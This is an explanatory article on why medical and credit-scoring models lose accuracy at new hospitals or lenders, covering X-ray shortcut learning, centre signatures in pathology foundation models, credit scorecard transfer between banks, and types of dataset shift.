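Early in the pandemic, many teams built COVID-19 classifiers by taking all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their positive images were 408 X-rays gathered mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, and their negative images came from the NIH collection. The networks did very well on held-back images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

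The researchers checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the loss. Simpler networks did no better at the new hospitals. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had normal-looking lungs. Networks trained on the Spanish data also failed on the other images, even though both the positive and negative Spanish X-rays came from one region.

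DeGrave and colleagues then tried to identify the shortcuts. They first used saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that most affect a network's output. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Next, the researchers trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders.

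Finally, they edited images by hand. When they moved the side marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the classifier's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects. These edits are the strongest evidence in the study because the prediction changed while the patient's lungs stayed the same.

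Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones, and attributed the gap to differences in X-ray machines and in how patients were positioned. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both differences in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in the three collections curated by medical professionals, which could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

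External validation can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat it, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for classifiers of this condition. A classifier that relies on the drain could have a high AUROC at every hospital and still miss newly arrived patients who don't have one yet. Epic's first sepsis model may have a similar weakness, since its scores tended to rise after clinicians had started to act.

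### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned. Laboratories use different staining procedures and scanners, so the same tissue can look different in scans from different laboratories.

Many recent pathology classifiers start from a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on a huge collection of tissue images, mostly without labels. The model converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and developers can then train a small classifier on these embeddings for a specific task, such as finding tumours. The pre-training images often come from many laboratories, but this variety may not make the model less sensitive to differences between laboratories, because the training rewards it for capturing any recurring pattern in the images, including those produced by stains and scanners.

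de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten models on 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. They counted how many of these neighbours had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre, and divided the first total by the second. A result above 1 means that the model groups images more by cancer type than by centre. Only one model, Virchow2, passed that mark, with 1.2. From the embeddings of another model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier could identify the centre 99% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

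A larger team that included de Jong then built PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 tissue classes from 34 centres. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* and found weaknesses in all of them. PathoROB's robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of neighbours that match an image in tissue class, counting only neighbours that match it in tissue class or centre but not both. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. The final version of the study appeared in June 2026. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work with the pathology company Aignostics, says the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy.

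A medical centre's signature is easy to detect even with a model not specialised for tissue. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) included a network trained on ordinary photographs as a control, and the medical centre could be predicted from that network's embeddings with 91% accuracy.

### When the signature leads to a wrong diagnosis

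A model can encode which hospital an image came from without causing harm, as long as the classifier built on it doesn't use that information. Whether the classifier uses it depends on the images it was trained on. If one hospital supplied mostly images of tumours and another mostly images of healthy tissue, the hospital predicts the diagnosis, and the classifier can improve its training accuracy by using it.

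BIFOLD describes a classifier that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue, and then confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. De Jong and colleagues studied such mistakes more systematically. Their classifier gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so they could see which neighbours had caused an error. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch, compared with the one in five expected by chance.

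These tests don't quite reproduce a move to a new hospital, because the classifier's training images included some from the patch's own centre. A hospital outside the training group contributed no training images. Its slides may resemble those of one of the training centres, or of none, so the errors are harder to predict.

Grisi and colleagues tested both situations. They first gave every image a score for how strongly the centre affects its position among the embeddings:

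score = (distance to wrong tissue − distance to right tissue) / (distance to wrong tissue + distance to right tissue)

"Wrong tissue" means the five nearest images from the same centre that show a different tissue class. "Right tissue" means the five nearest images from other centres that show the same class. A positive score means biology matters more than the centre for that image. With a score of 0.2, for example, the wrong tissue is 1.5 times as far away as the right tissue.

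On patches of lymph-node tissue, the median scores of 20 pathology models ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. Thirteen of the medians were positive, but even Virchow2, which shared the highest median, scored zero or less on 13% of the images. For Hibou-L, the worst model, the share was 99%. Both models' embeddings distinguished tumour from normal tissue at least 97% of the time, so the two would have looked nearly the same on an ordinary accuracy test.

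The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the embeddings and gradually strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis in the training data. Models with higher median scores lost less accuracy. The rank correlation between score and loss of accuracy was strong at the training centres (0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets, where 1 means a perfect match) and weaker at centres the classifiers had never seen (0.64 to 0.85). In a separate test of four models that analyse whole slides of prostate tissue, the shortcut reduced above-chance accuracy at the training centres by 6.5% to 24.5%.

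The signature can cause diagnostic errors. But researchers set up the link between hospital and diagnosis in these experiments, so we can't tell from the results how often patients receive a wrong diagnosis for this reason.

### Classifiers that kept their accuracy

Some classifiers rank patients as well or better at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. On the findings that each outside dataset shared with the NIH, the first network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The second network's average also fell at Stanford and rose in Hanoi.

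The improvement in Hanoi probably reflects better labels. Five radiologists agreed on the labels for the Hanoi images, whereas a computer program extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports. Mistakes in the NIH labels would count against the network in the NIH test even when it was right. The Hanoi images may also have been easier to compare because they were all taken from the same direction, while the NIH collection mixed two views. Zech and colleagues used the same network design and NIH collection, and their classifier did worse at Mount Sinai, where the labels were looser.

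The first network ranked the Stanford images well for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), with an AUROC above 0.82, but it missed almost all the cases. With the threshold set on NIH data, it detected less than 1% of cases at Stanford, compared with 42% at the NIH. This can happen when scores are lower overall at the new hospital, and the hospital can correct it by resetting the threshold on local images.

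Since the networks made different errors at each hospital, a warning about individual mistakes would have been useful. Vendors and guidelines often recommend heatmaps for this purpose, assuming that doctors will notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues found little support for this assumption. For 57.5% of findings at Stanford, the hottest point on the first network's heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined, compared with 88.8% when radiologists marked a point themselves.

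The researchers also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and whether this helped to identify wrong predictions. At the NIH, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, after allowing for the network's confidence, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. Confidence was a better guide to which findings were wrong. Of the first network's positive findings in Hanoi, 57% were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that share to 42%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%.

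This need not conflict with the COVID-19 study, where heatmaps were so useful that DeGrave and colleagues wanted hospitals to require such explanations before using a model. They used the maps to form suspicions about a classifier as a whole and then confirmed those suspicions by editing images, which a doctor with one patient and one heatmap can't do.

### What reduces the effect

The most direct remedy is to break the link between hospital and disease in the training data. When Zech and colleagues gave both training hospitals the same share of pneumonia, the model's AUROC in Indiana matched its AUROC on their internal test. But to balance hospitals as different as Mount Sinai and the NIH, a developer must discard many images and know which differences to balance. Balancing is impossible if every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another.

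More varied training data also helps. In the PathoROB study, models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69 according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* concludes that the diversity of the data matters more than its volume. Network size seems to matter less. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve pathology foundation models were more robust than older networks to eleven realistic kinds of image disturbance, but that mid-sized models did at least as well as larger ones.

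Even a few varied slides may help a hospital adapt a model. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* describes controlled experiments that varied the stain and scanner for soft-tissue tumours, a rare and diverse group. Three foundation models, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training set included a small number of slides with different staining.

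Laboratories can also try to remove the differences between centres. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of each slide to a common standard before the model processes it, and batch correction adjusts the resulting embeddings so that those from different centres overlap. Neither step requires retraining the foundation model. Kömen and colleagues found that using more robust models and applying such corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it.

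Retraining has produced larger gains in robustness. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2 grouped lymph-node images partly by which of five Dutch centres they came from, and not at all by whether they contained cancer. Afterwards, it grouped them largely by cancer and hardly at all by centre. The fine-tuning used no images from these five centres, so the improvement carried over to new hospitals.

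Filiot and colleagues, who work at Waiv, a company that develops such models, report a 43% improvement in the models' positions in a ranking of accuracy on other tasks. The scores themselves changed less. On one set of 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks, the average rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100, so accuracy didn't suffer. However, the method did not make every model robust. After fine-tuning, the original Phikon scored only 0.24 for robustness on the lymph-node images.

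Attempts to remove information about the source from X-ray models have been less successful. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) tried several methods, and the one that hid the source best also reduced accuracy the most. They had to infer the source from how the files were organised, so it may not correspond exactly to a hospital. In a separate experiment, they trained a network on NIH images while penalising it for features that distinguished these from Stanford's. As the penalty grew, the network's accuracy on Stanford's images rose and then fell.

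de Jong and colleagues suggest a reason for such losses. Hospitals treat different patients, so the features that identify a hospital overlap with features that reflect real illness, and a method that removes one may damage the other. Fine-tuning on tissue images may avoid much of this damage because a change of stain or scanner leaves the tissue itself unchanged.

Bouaziz and colleagues found that a network first trained on unlabelled chest X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.88 at Stanford, compared with 0.85 for one first trained on labelled photographs. They had no records of repeated runs, so they could not say whether chance explains the difference.

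Developers can also create examples that the training data lacks. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that adds a single abnormality to a real X-ray and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Training on both these images and real ones largely removed the shortcuts the researchers tested for. However, each altered image gained only one abnormality, and the classifier began to underestimate the chance of a second abnormality in patients who already had one. On X-rays from other hospitals, it was still less accurate than models trained on much larger collections of real patients' X-rays.

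## Do credit models fail when they move between lenders?

When researchers swapped credit models among six large US banks, another bank's model usually did worse than a bank's own, and in one case it was worse than using no model. Some scorecards built from several lenders' borrowers, however, have done almost as well as a lender's own. A credit scorecard also has less room for hidden shortcuts than a network that reads X-rays, because a simple one uses only a dozen or so inputs, such as occupation, age and time at the present address, and the lender can read the weight of each.

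### How past accounts become points

Andreeva, Ansell and Crook, in *Credit Scoring in the Context of the European Integration*, built scorecards for a retail card with a widely used method. They divided each characteristic into classes, such as "married", "single" and "divorced" for marital status. For each class they calculated a weight of evidence, which compares its share of the good accounts with its share of the bad ones:

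weight of evidence = ln [(good accounts in the class / all good accounts) / (bad accounts in the class / all bad accounts)]

Suppose a lender has 900 good accounts and 100 bad ones, and tenants hold 200 of the good accounts and 40 of the bad. Tenants make up 22% of the good accounts but 40% of the bad ones, so their weight of evidence is −0.59. The other borrowers, with 700 good accounts and 60 bad, have a weight of evidence of +0.26.

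Characteristics overlap. Tenants tend to be younger, for example, so adding up the separate weights would count some of the same risk twice. Logistic regression avoids this by estimating all the weights together:

ln (p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the account stays good, each x describes one of the applicant's characteristics, and the regression estimates the values of α and β that best fit the past accounts. The lender can then convert each term into points.

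A custom scorecard can use anything the lender records, but a generic scorecard can use only the characteristics that all contributing lenders record in a comparable way.

### How past decisions distort the data

A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, a problem researchers call selective labels. The company behind the retail card had refused 37% of applicants in the Netherlands, 41% in Belgium and 45% in Germany, so it had no repayment record for any of them.

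A made-up example shows how this can mislead another lender. Lender A receives 1,000 applications from people who once missed a payment on another loan. Its staff ask these applicants about their savings, accept the 200 who have some and refuse the rest, but don't record the answers.

| Applicants who once missed a payment | With savings | Without savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
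| Share who would go bad | 5% | 25% | 21% |
| Bad accounts if Lender A accepts only those with savings | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bad accounts if Lender B accepts everyone | 10 | 200 | 210 |

Suppose 5% of Lender A's other borrowers also go bad. In its records, people who once missed a payment are no riskier than anyone else, so its scorecard deducts no points for a missed payment. Lender B buys the scorecard and accepts all 1,000 people without asking about savings. It expects 50 of the accounts to go bad, but 210 do.

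Lender A could not have found the problem by testing the scorecard on accounts it had held back, because its staff had screened those borrowers too. As with the lactate order in a sepsis model, the risk that a missed payment indicates depends on what staff did.

Developers try to correct for selective labels with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) cites one such method, a self-learning framework that Kozodoi and colleagues proposed in 2020. Reject inference would not help in the example if the developer had to rely on Lender A's records. Their only evidence about people who had missed a payment comes from those with savings, so the developer would again estimate that 5% go bad.

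Repayment records from the missing group are more useful. *Transfer Learning Using Logistic Regression in Credit Scoring* (2012) considers a bank that has a scoring rule for its existing customers and wants to lend to other people. It proposes seven ways to combine the old rule with the records of some borrowers who were not customers.

### Six US banks' models on one another's accounts

*Risk and risk management in the credit card industry* (Butaru, Chen and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct test of moving credit models between large banks. It uses credit card records that a US regulator collected from six major banks, with about six million accounts in the sample at any one time. Its models predict which existing cardholders will fall 90 days behind, so that the bank can cut their credit limits before they run up more debt.

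The researchers trained separate models for each bank, using 87 inputs, and tested them on later periods. One of their measures was the F-measure, which is high only when PPV and sensitivity are both high:

F = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

When decision trees predicted delinquency over the next two quarters, the mean F-measure ranged from 63.8% at Bank 4 to 81.6% at Bank 3. Bank 3's trees had an average positive predictive value (PPV) of 76% and a sensitivity of 88%, while both were about 64% at Bank 4. Each model was tested on its own bank's customers, so this range doesn't measure how well a model performs at another bank. Prevalence may explain some of the range, since PPV depends on it and annual delinquency rates varied from 1.36% to 4.36%.

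A referee suggested a further experiment, in which the researchers applied each bank's decision trees to the other five banks' accounts. They measured the result by the money a bank would save if it froze the credit limit of every flagged account. Freezing an account that is about to go bad saves the extra debt, which they set at 30% of the balance. Freezing a good account drives the customer away and costs about 13.5% of the balance in lost profit. Each false alarm therefore cancels about 45% of the saving from one correct flag:

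value added = (bad accounts flagged − 0.45 × good accounts flagged) / all bad accounts

Perfect foresight would score 100%, and doing nothing scores zero. The two-quarter forecasts gave these averages, in per cent:

| Tested at | Bank 1's model | Bank 2's model | Bank 3's model | Bank 4's model | Bank 5's model | Bank 6's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 50.7 (own) | 17.3 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 37.9 | 3.9 |
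| Bank 2 | 39.9 | 52.4 (own) | 45.4 | 46.6 | 44.8 | 40.5 |
| Bank 3 | −29.6 | 31.8 | 75.5 (own) | 45.6 | 41.8 | 23.2 |
| Bank 4 | 41.0 | 42.7 | 1.8 | 47.3 (own) | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Bank 5 | 51.0 | 28.1 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 56.3 (own) | 28.2 |
| Bank 6 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 22.2 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 45.2 (own) |

On average, a bank's own model captured 55% of the possible savings and a borrowed model captured 34%. The bank's own model was better in 27 of the 30 comparisons. Still, 29 of the 30 borrowed models were better than doing nothing. The exception, Bank 1's model at Bank 3, flagged so many good accounts that it would have lost Bank 3 money.

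The three borrowed models that beat the local one all did so at Bank 6. That bank's own model did badly on two of the six test dates and captured 53% to 57% on the other four, so the borrowed models probably did better more because the local model was unstable than because they were unusually good.

A model's performance at its own bank poorly predicted its performance at the others. Bank 4's model had the lowest F-measure at its own bank, but it captured an average of 47% at the other five, more than any other model. Bank 3's model had the highest F-measure at its own bank but was almost useless at Bank 4.

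Every model did worse on longer forecasts. At three quarters ahead, value added averaged 25% for a bank's own model and 11% for a borrowed one. All five borrowed models had negative value added at Bank 5, where the bank's own model reached only 9%.

Differences in how the banks manage accounts probably explain part of the loss. Whether the bank had frozen the customer's credit line was one of the most informative inputs at Bank 4 (average rank 1.3), but it ranked 48.7 at Bank 3. A freeze is the bank's decision, so it means something different at a bank that freezes accounts for other reasons. Three of the banks were 4.8 to 13.2 times as likely to cut the limit on an account that the models predicted would go bad as on an average account, while two rarely cut the limits on such accounts. If a cut keeps some accounts from going bad, the outcome label also reflects the bank's policy.

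Butaru and colleagues conclude that no single model applies to all six banks, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a model trained at one bank often does much worse at another. They did not train a model on all six banks' accounts together. Such a model would be closer to the generic scorecard a lender would buy. Some of the drop in performance may come from the threshold, which a receiving bank could reset.

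### Why simple scorecards can travel well

A scorecard that adds up weighted inputs may be less sensitive to a move between lenders than a decision tree, because large changes to the weights in a linear model often make little difference to how well it predicts. This is called the flat-maximum effect.

Suppose two lenders score applicants on time in their job and time at their address, both measured on a standard scale. One lender gives the job twice the weight of the address, and the other does the reverse. If the two characteristics have a correlation of 0.5, the scores have a correlation of 0.93, so the lenders would rank most applicants similarly despite their different weights.

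The effect depends on each input being a good sign at both lenders or a bad sign at both. If a long time at one address were a bad sign among the second lender's applicants, that lender would subtract the double weight instead of adding it. The correlation between the two scores would then be −0.33, so applicants who scored well with one lender would tend to score badly with the other. The effect also applies only to ranking, so two scorecards can rank applicants in the same order and still differ in calibration.

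Overstreet, Bradley and Kemp tested the idea in *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* (1992). They had scorecards for ten credit unions (small lenders owned by their members) in the southeastern United States. They averaged the weights from five of the scorecards and tried the resulting generic scorecard on borrowers from the other five credit unions. In every case its performance was very close to that of the credit union's own scorecard. This was a test of transfer because none of the generic scorecard's weights came from the lenders it was tested on.

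However, the data were old and lacked some credit bureau information. Overstreet and Bradley collected better records between 1988 and 1991 and reported an even stronger result for generic scorecards in *Applicability of generic linear scoring models in the US credit-union environment* (1996).

Desai, Overstreet and Crook (1996) tested neural networks and simpler methods at three credit unions, and found that generic models did worse than custom ones, particularly at identifying bad loans. Missed bad loans are usually the expensive mistakes, and a figure for overall accuracy can hide them. They also tried a modular neural network, but it could not accommodate the differences between the credit unions. On this evidence, a small lender could reasonably use a generic scorecard, but it should check how many of its bad loans the scorecard catches.

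Simpler models aren't necessarily more stable either. In the study of six US banks, logistic regression generally did worse than decision trees even at the bank that supplied its training data. On one test date at Bank 2, it flagged so many good accounts that its value added was −1,201%. The researchers did not test the logistic models at other banks, so we don't know whether these models would have transferred better than the trees.

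### One card in three countries

Andreeva and colleagues compared a generic scorecard with national ones for the same retail card in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. They used customers whom the company had accepted between November 1998 and December 1999 and followed them until November 2000. An account counted as bad if it was ever two months in arrears, because too few accounts reached three months. The researchers trained on 70% of the accounts and tested on the rest, with these AUROCs:

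| | Belgium | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic scorecard | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.731 |
| National scorecard, same characteristics | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| National scorecard, all local characteristics | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

With the same 16 characteristics available, the generic scorecard scored less than 0.01 below the national ones. The national scorecards had reached similar accuracy even though the characteristics differed in importance between countries. The number of dependants ranked second in Belgium and eighth in Germany and the Netherlands, while the spouse's age ranked third in Germany and last in the Netherlands. Similar accuracy despite these differences is what one would expect from the flat-maximum effect.

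Local information improved accuracy more than local weights did. Adding 23 variables to the German scorecard, eight of them from credit bureaus, raised its AUROC by 0.050. A lender that buys a generic scorecard may therefore lose accuracy mainly because the scorecard leaves out information the lender already has about its applicants.

The generic and national scorecards would have made the same decision for 92% of people in Belgium and about 94% in the Netherlands and Germany. Agreement would be high even by chance, because both scorecards accepted most people. Each refused about 12% of the Belgians in the test, and two unrelated scorecards with that refusal rate would agree on 79% of cases. Of the people whom the national scorecard refused, the generic one would have accepted about a third in Belgium, about a quarter in Germany and about a fifth in the Netherlands.

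Two scorecards with nearly the same AUROC can favour different kinds of applicant. Belgian applicants accepted only by the national scorecard had a median age of 25, and 36% lived with their parents. Those accepted only by the generic scorecard had a median age of 29 and were more likely to be divorced or to rent a flat.

Selective labels limit this study too. Everyone in the test had already passed the company's screening, and the scorecards' results might differ more for applicants the company had refused. The generic scorecard was also trained on customers from all three countries, so it wasn't tested on a new one. An earlier European scorecard, by Platts and Howe in 1997, did worse than national ones. Andreeva and colleagues suggest that their better result is partly due to the similarity of the three countries, and that a pair such as Ireland and Italy might be harder to combine.

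### Brazilian banks' own models lost their lead

In *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, a working paper from Brazil's central bank, Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026) compared how well generic and custom scorecards work on future loans. They used small-business loans from 425 financial institutions, about 200,000 loans a month. Every March and September from 2014 to 2017, they trained one model on all the loans, one on each of the five largest banks' loans, and one on the loans from the remaining institutions.

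All the models used LASSO, a form of regression that drops unhelpful inputs, to predict whether a loan would be at least 90 days overdue. For each bank, the researchers measured the correlation between the predictions and what happened. The bank-specific model was better in 46 of 48 comparisons on the loans used for training, and in 42 on held-back loans from the same month. Twelve months later, it was better in only 26.

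The results varied widely by bank. A year later, the bank-specific model was still better in all eight comparisons at Bank E but in only one of eight at Bank C. Two of Bank C's models had overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the training loans. Their correlation with defaults fell by more than 40% on the held-back loans from the same month. The population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of scores has moved, also flagged both models. In most other cases, the difference between the two kinds of model was small.

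These results are consistent with those from the six US banks. The Brazilian pooled model was trained on loans from all the banks and included an adjustment for each one, whereas the transferred US models were trained without any of the receiving bank's accounts. Together, the studies suggest that a lender gains from having its own borrowers in the training data, but may not need a model trained only on them.

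A lender can't wait a year to choose a model, so Yoshida and colleagues also looked for ways to predict which of the two would do better. Their best method averages the two models' predictions for each current loan, treats that average as the loan's true chance of default, simulates defaults 1,000 times and picks the model that matches the simulated defaults better in most runs. It chose correctly in 34 of 48 cases, compared with 30 for picking the model that had done better on held-back loans. That is a small advantage, especially as the same banks appear in the data repeatedly.

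### A model trained on one database and used on another

Lenders sometimes apply a model to the same kind of borrower but use data from a different source. In *Cross-Domain Behavioral Credit Modeling*, Didkovskyi, Jean and colleagues (2024) trained a model of Italian companies on 2.9 million records from Experian, a private credit bureau, and applied it to the Bank of Italy's Central Credit Register. The register covers more lenders but has less detail. For example, it reports total balances by type of loan instead of individual contracts, so the researchers had to infer from a falling balance that a company had paid off a loan.

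The model kept most of its ability to rank companies, with an AUROC of 0.920 on later Experian data and 0.903 on 1,972 companies in the register. Its sensitivity and specificity barely changed. But 18.6% of the register companies had defaulted, compared with 3.5% in the training data, which the researchers attribute partly to the focus of illimity, an Italian bank, on riskier companies. Because of this higher default rate, about 40% of the companies the model flagged in the register had defaulted, compared with about 10% in the Experian test. The researchers did not report whether the model's probabilities were still accurate in this riskier group.

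Scores for individual companies were less consistent. The researchers compared the predictions from each database for 180 companies that appeared in both. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.25. If there are no ties, the two sets of predictions put a pair of companies in the same order about 62% of the time. A company's rating could therefore depend heavily on which database the bank consulted, even though the model had an AUROC above 0.9 on both.

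Models that predict how much a lender will recover from a defaulted loan may transfer less well than models that rank borrowers. In *Transfer Learning for Credit Recovery Rates*, Gerling, Peng and colleagues are using artificial data to simulate moves between loan portfolios. Their preliminary results suggest that even minor differences in the inputs can change the distribution of losses enough to make a transferred model unhelpful. Tests on real portfolios would be needed to tell how often this happens.

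### Why failures in live use are hard to see

These studies mostly tested models on past records, so they estimate what a borrowed model would have done. If a borrowed model fails in actual use at a bank, the failure may never become public. Butaru and colleagues' data agreement barred them from publishing anything that could identify a bank, so outsiders cannot find out which bank's model would have lost money at Bank 3. They left out each bank's actual delinquency rate for the same reason, and they did not investigate which business practices might explain the results when they swapped models.

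Failures also take a long time to appear. If a bank adopts a scorecard in January and counts an account as bad when it falls 90 days behind within a year, it won't have complete results for January's loans until the following January. By then it will have made 11 more months of loans with the same scorecard. The economy may also have changed, which makes it harder to tell whether the scorecard caused any poor results.

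Even a bank that waits to see whether loans are repaid will find only some of the scorecard's mistakes. It can count the accepted borrowers who failed to repay, but it has no record of how many rejected applicants would have repaid. A scorecard from another lender can therefore turn away too many good applicants and still look successful in the bank's own figures.

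## How can a loss of accuracy be traced to a change in the data?

A hospital or bank that finds a borrowed model performing badly needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. If a hospital's patients are older than those at the source institution, training on more older patients may help. If its laboratory reports results in different units, somebody has to convert them, and more training data would do little good. AUROC and PPV can't distinguish between these causes. Statistical methods can distinguish between some of them, but the most informative methods require data on local outcomes.

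### Types of shift

Let X stand for the inputs recorded about a case, such as age, lactate or past payments, and Y for its outcome label. P(X) is the distribution of inputs across all cases, P(Y) is the distribution of outcomes, and P(Y | X) is the distribution of outcomes among cases with particular inputs. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the usual definitions in these terms:

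- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The new hospital has older patients, but a 70-year-old with given readings is as likely to have sepsis as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Sepsis is rarer at the new hospital, but it looks the same in the records when it occurs.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes. Patients with the same recorded inputs have a different chance of sepsis.

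These types of shift overlap. In the earlier example of two hospitals where 10% and 2% of patients had sepsis, only prevalence changed, which is a label shift. But this lowered the chance that a flagged patient had sepsis from 47% to 14%, so P(Y | X) changed too. Butler and colleagues think several parts of the distribution usually change together in health care.

Concept shift often occurs because the records lack something important, rather than because the disease itself behaves differently in another city. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequency of concept shift in tabular data to missing variables and hidden common causes. In the example of Lender A and Lender B, unrecorded savings caused the shift.

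Practice shift is a change in how staff test, treat and record, and it can alter P(X), P(Y | X) or both. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "clinical presence" for the pattern of contacts between patients and staff that determines which measurements exist and when. This pattern can carry a lot of information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models given only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to published results for models that use the full record. A model that relies on staff activity may depend heavily on local routine, as Epic's first sepsis model seems to have done with antibiotic orders.

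Definitions change as well. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

Data errors can look like any of these shifts. American laboratories usually report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, and European ones in micromoles per litre. A healthy value is about 1 in the American unit and 88 in the European one. If a model trained on values in the American unit receives 88, it will treat a healthy patient as having severe kidney failure. Connecting the wrong database field to an input does similar damage and is harder to spot if the wrong values look plausible.

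Some fields have no proper equivalent at the other site. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) matched one Boston hospital's intensive-care records to those of other US hospitals. Pike had to drop a common scale of consciousness, because the databases coded it differently, and ventilation, because the second database had no comparable definition of when an episode began and ended.

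### Reweighting the source's cases

If the only change is a covariate shift, the receiving institution can estimate a model's performance on its own cases from the source's outcomes. Suppose a model sorts patients into high and low risk, and its accuracy is the share it sorts correctly:

| | Source | Receiving |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are younger | 80% | 40% |
| Share of patients who are older | 20% | 60% |
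| Accuracy among younger patients | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy among older patients | 75% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 77% |

Before the receiving hospital has any patient outcomes, it knows only its own age mix and the source hospital's figures. It can reweight the source's patients to match its own age mix, giving older patients more weight and younger ones less.

The general argument takes three lines. Let pₛ(x) and pᵣ(x) be the shares of cases with inputs x at the source and receiving institutions. (For continuous inputs these are densities, and integrals replace the sums.) Let ℓ(x) be the model's average loss on cases with those inputs, where loss is any measure of error. The expected loss at the receiving institution is the average of ℓ(x) over its own cases. Multiplying and dividing by pₛ(x) turns this into a weighted average over the source's cases:

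expected loss at receiving institution = Σ pᵣ(x) ℓ(x)

= Σ pₛ(x) × [pᵣ(x) / pₛ(x)] × ℓ(x)

= average over the source's cases of w(x) × loss, where w(x) = pᵣ(x) / pₛ(x)

In the example, the weights are 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for younger patients and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for older ones. The source's error rates are 5% and 25%, so the estimated error at the receiving hospital is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 25% = 17%. The hospital would expect an accuracy of 83%.

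The model's actual accuracy at the target hospital is 77%, because it is less accurate among the target's older patients than among the source's. The derivation uses one function ℓ(x) for both institutions, which is valid only if P(Y | X) is the same at both. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) differs, so the result is wrong even though the weights are correct.

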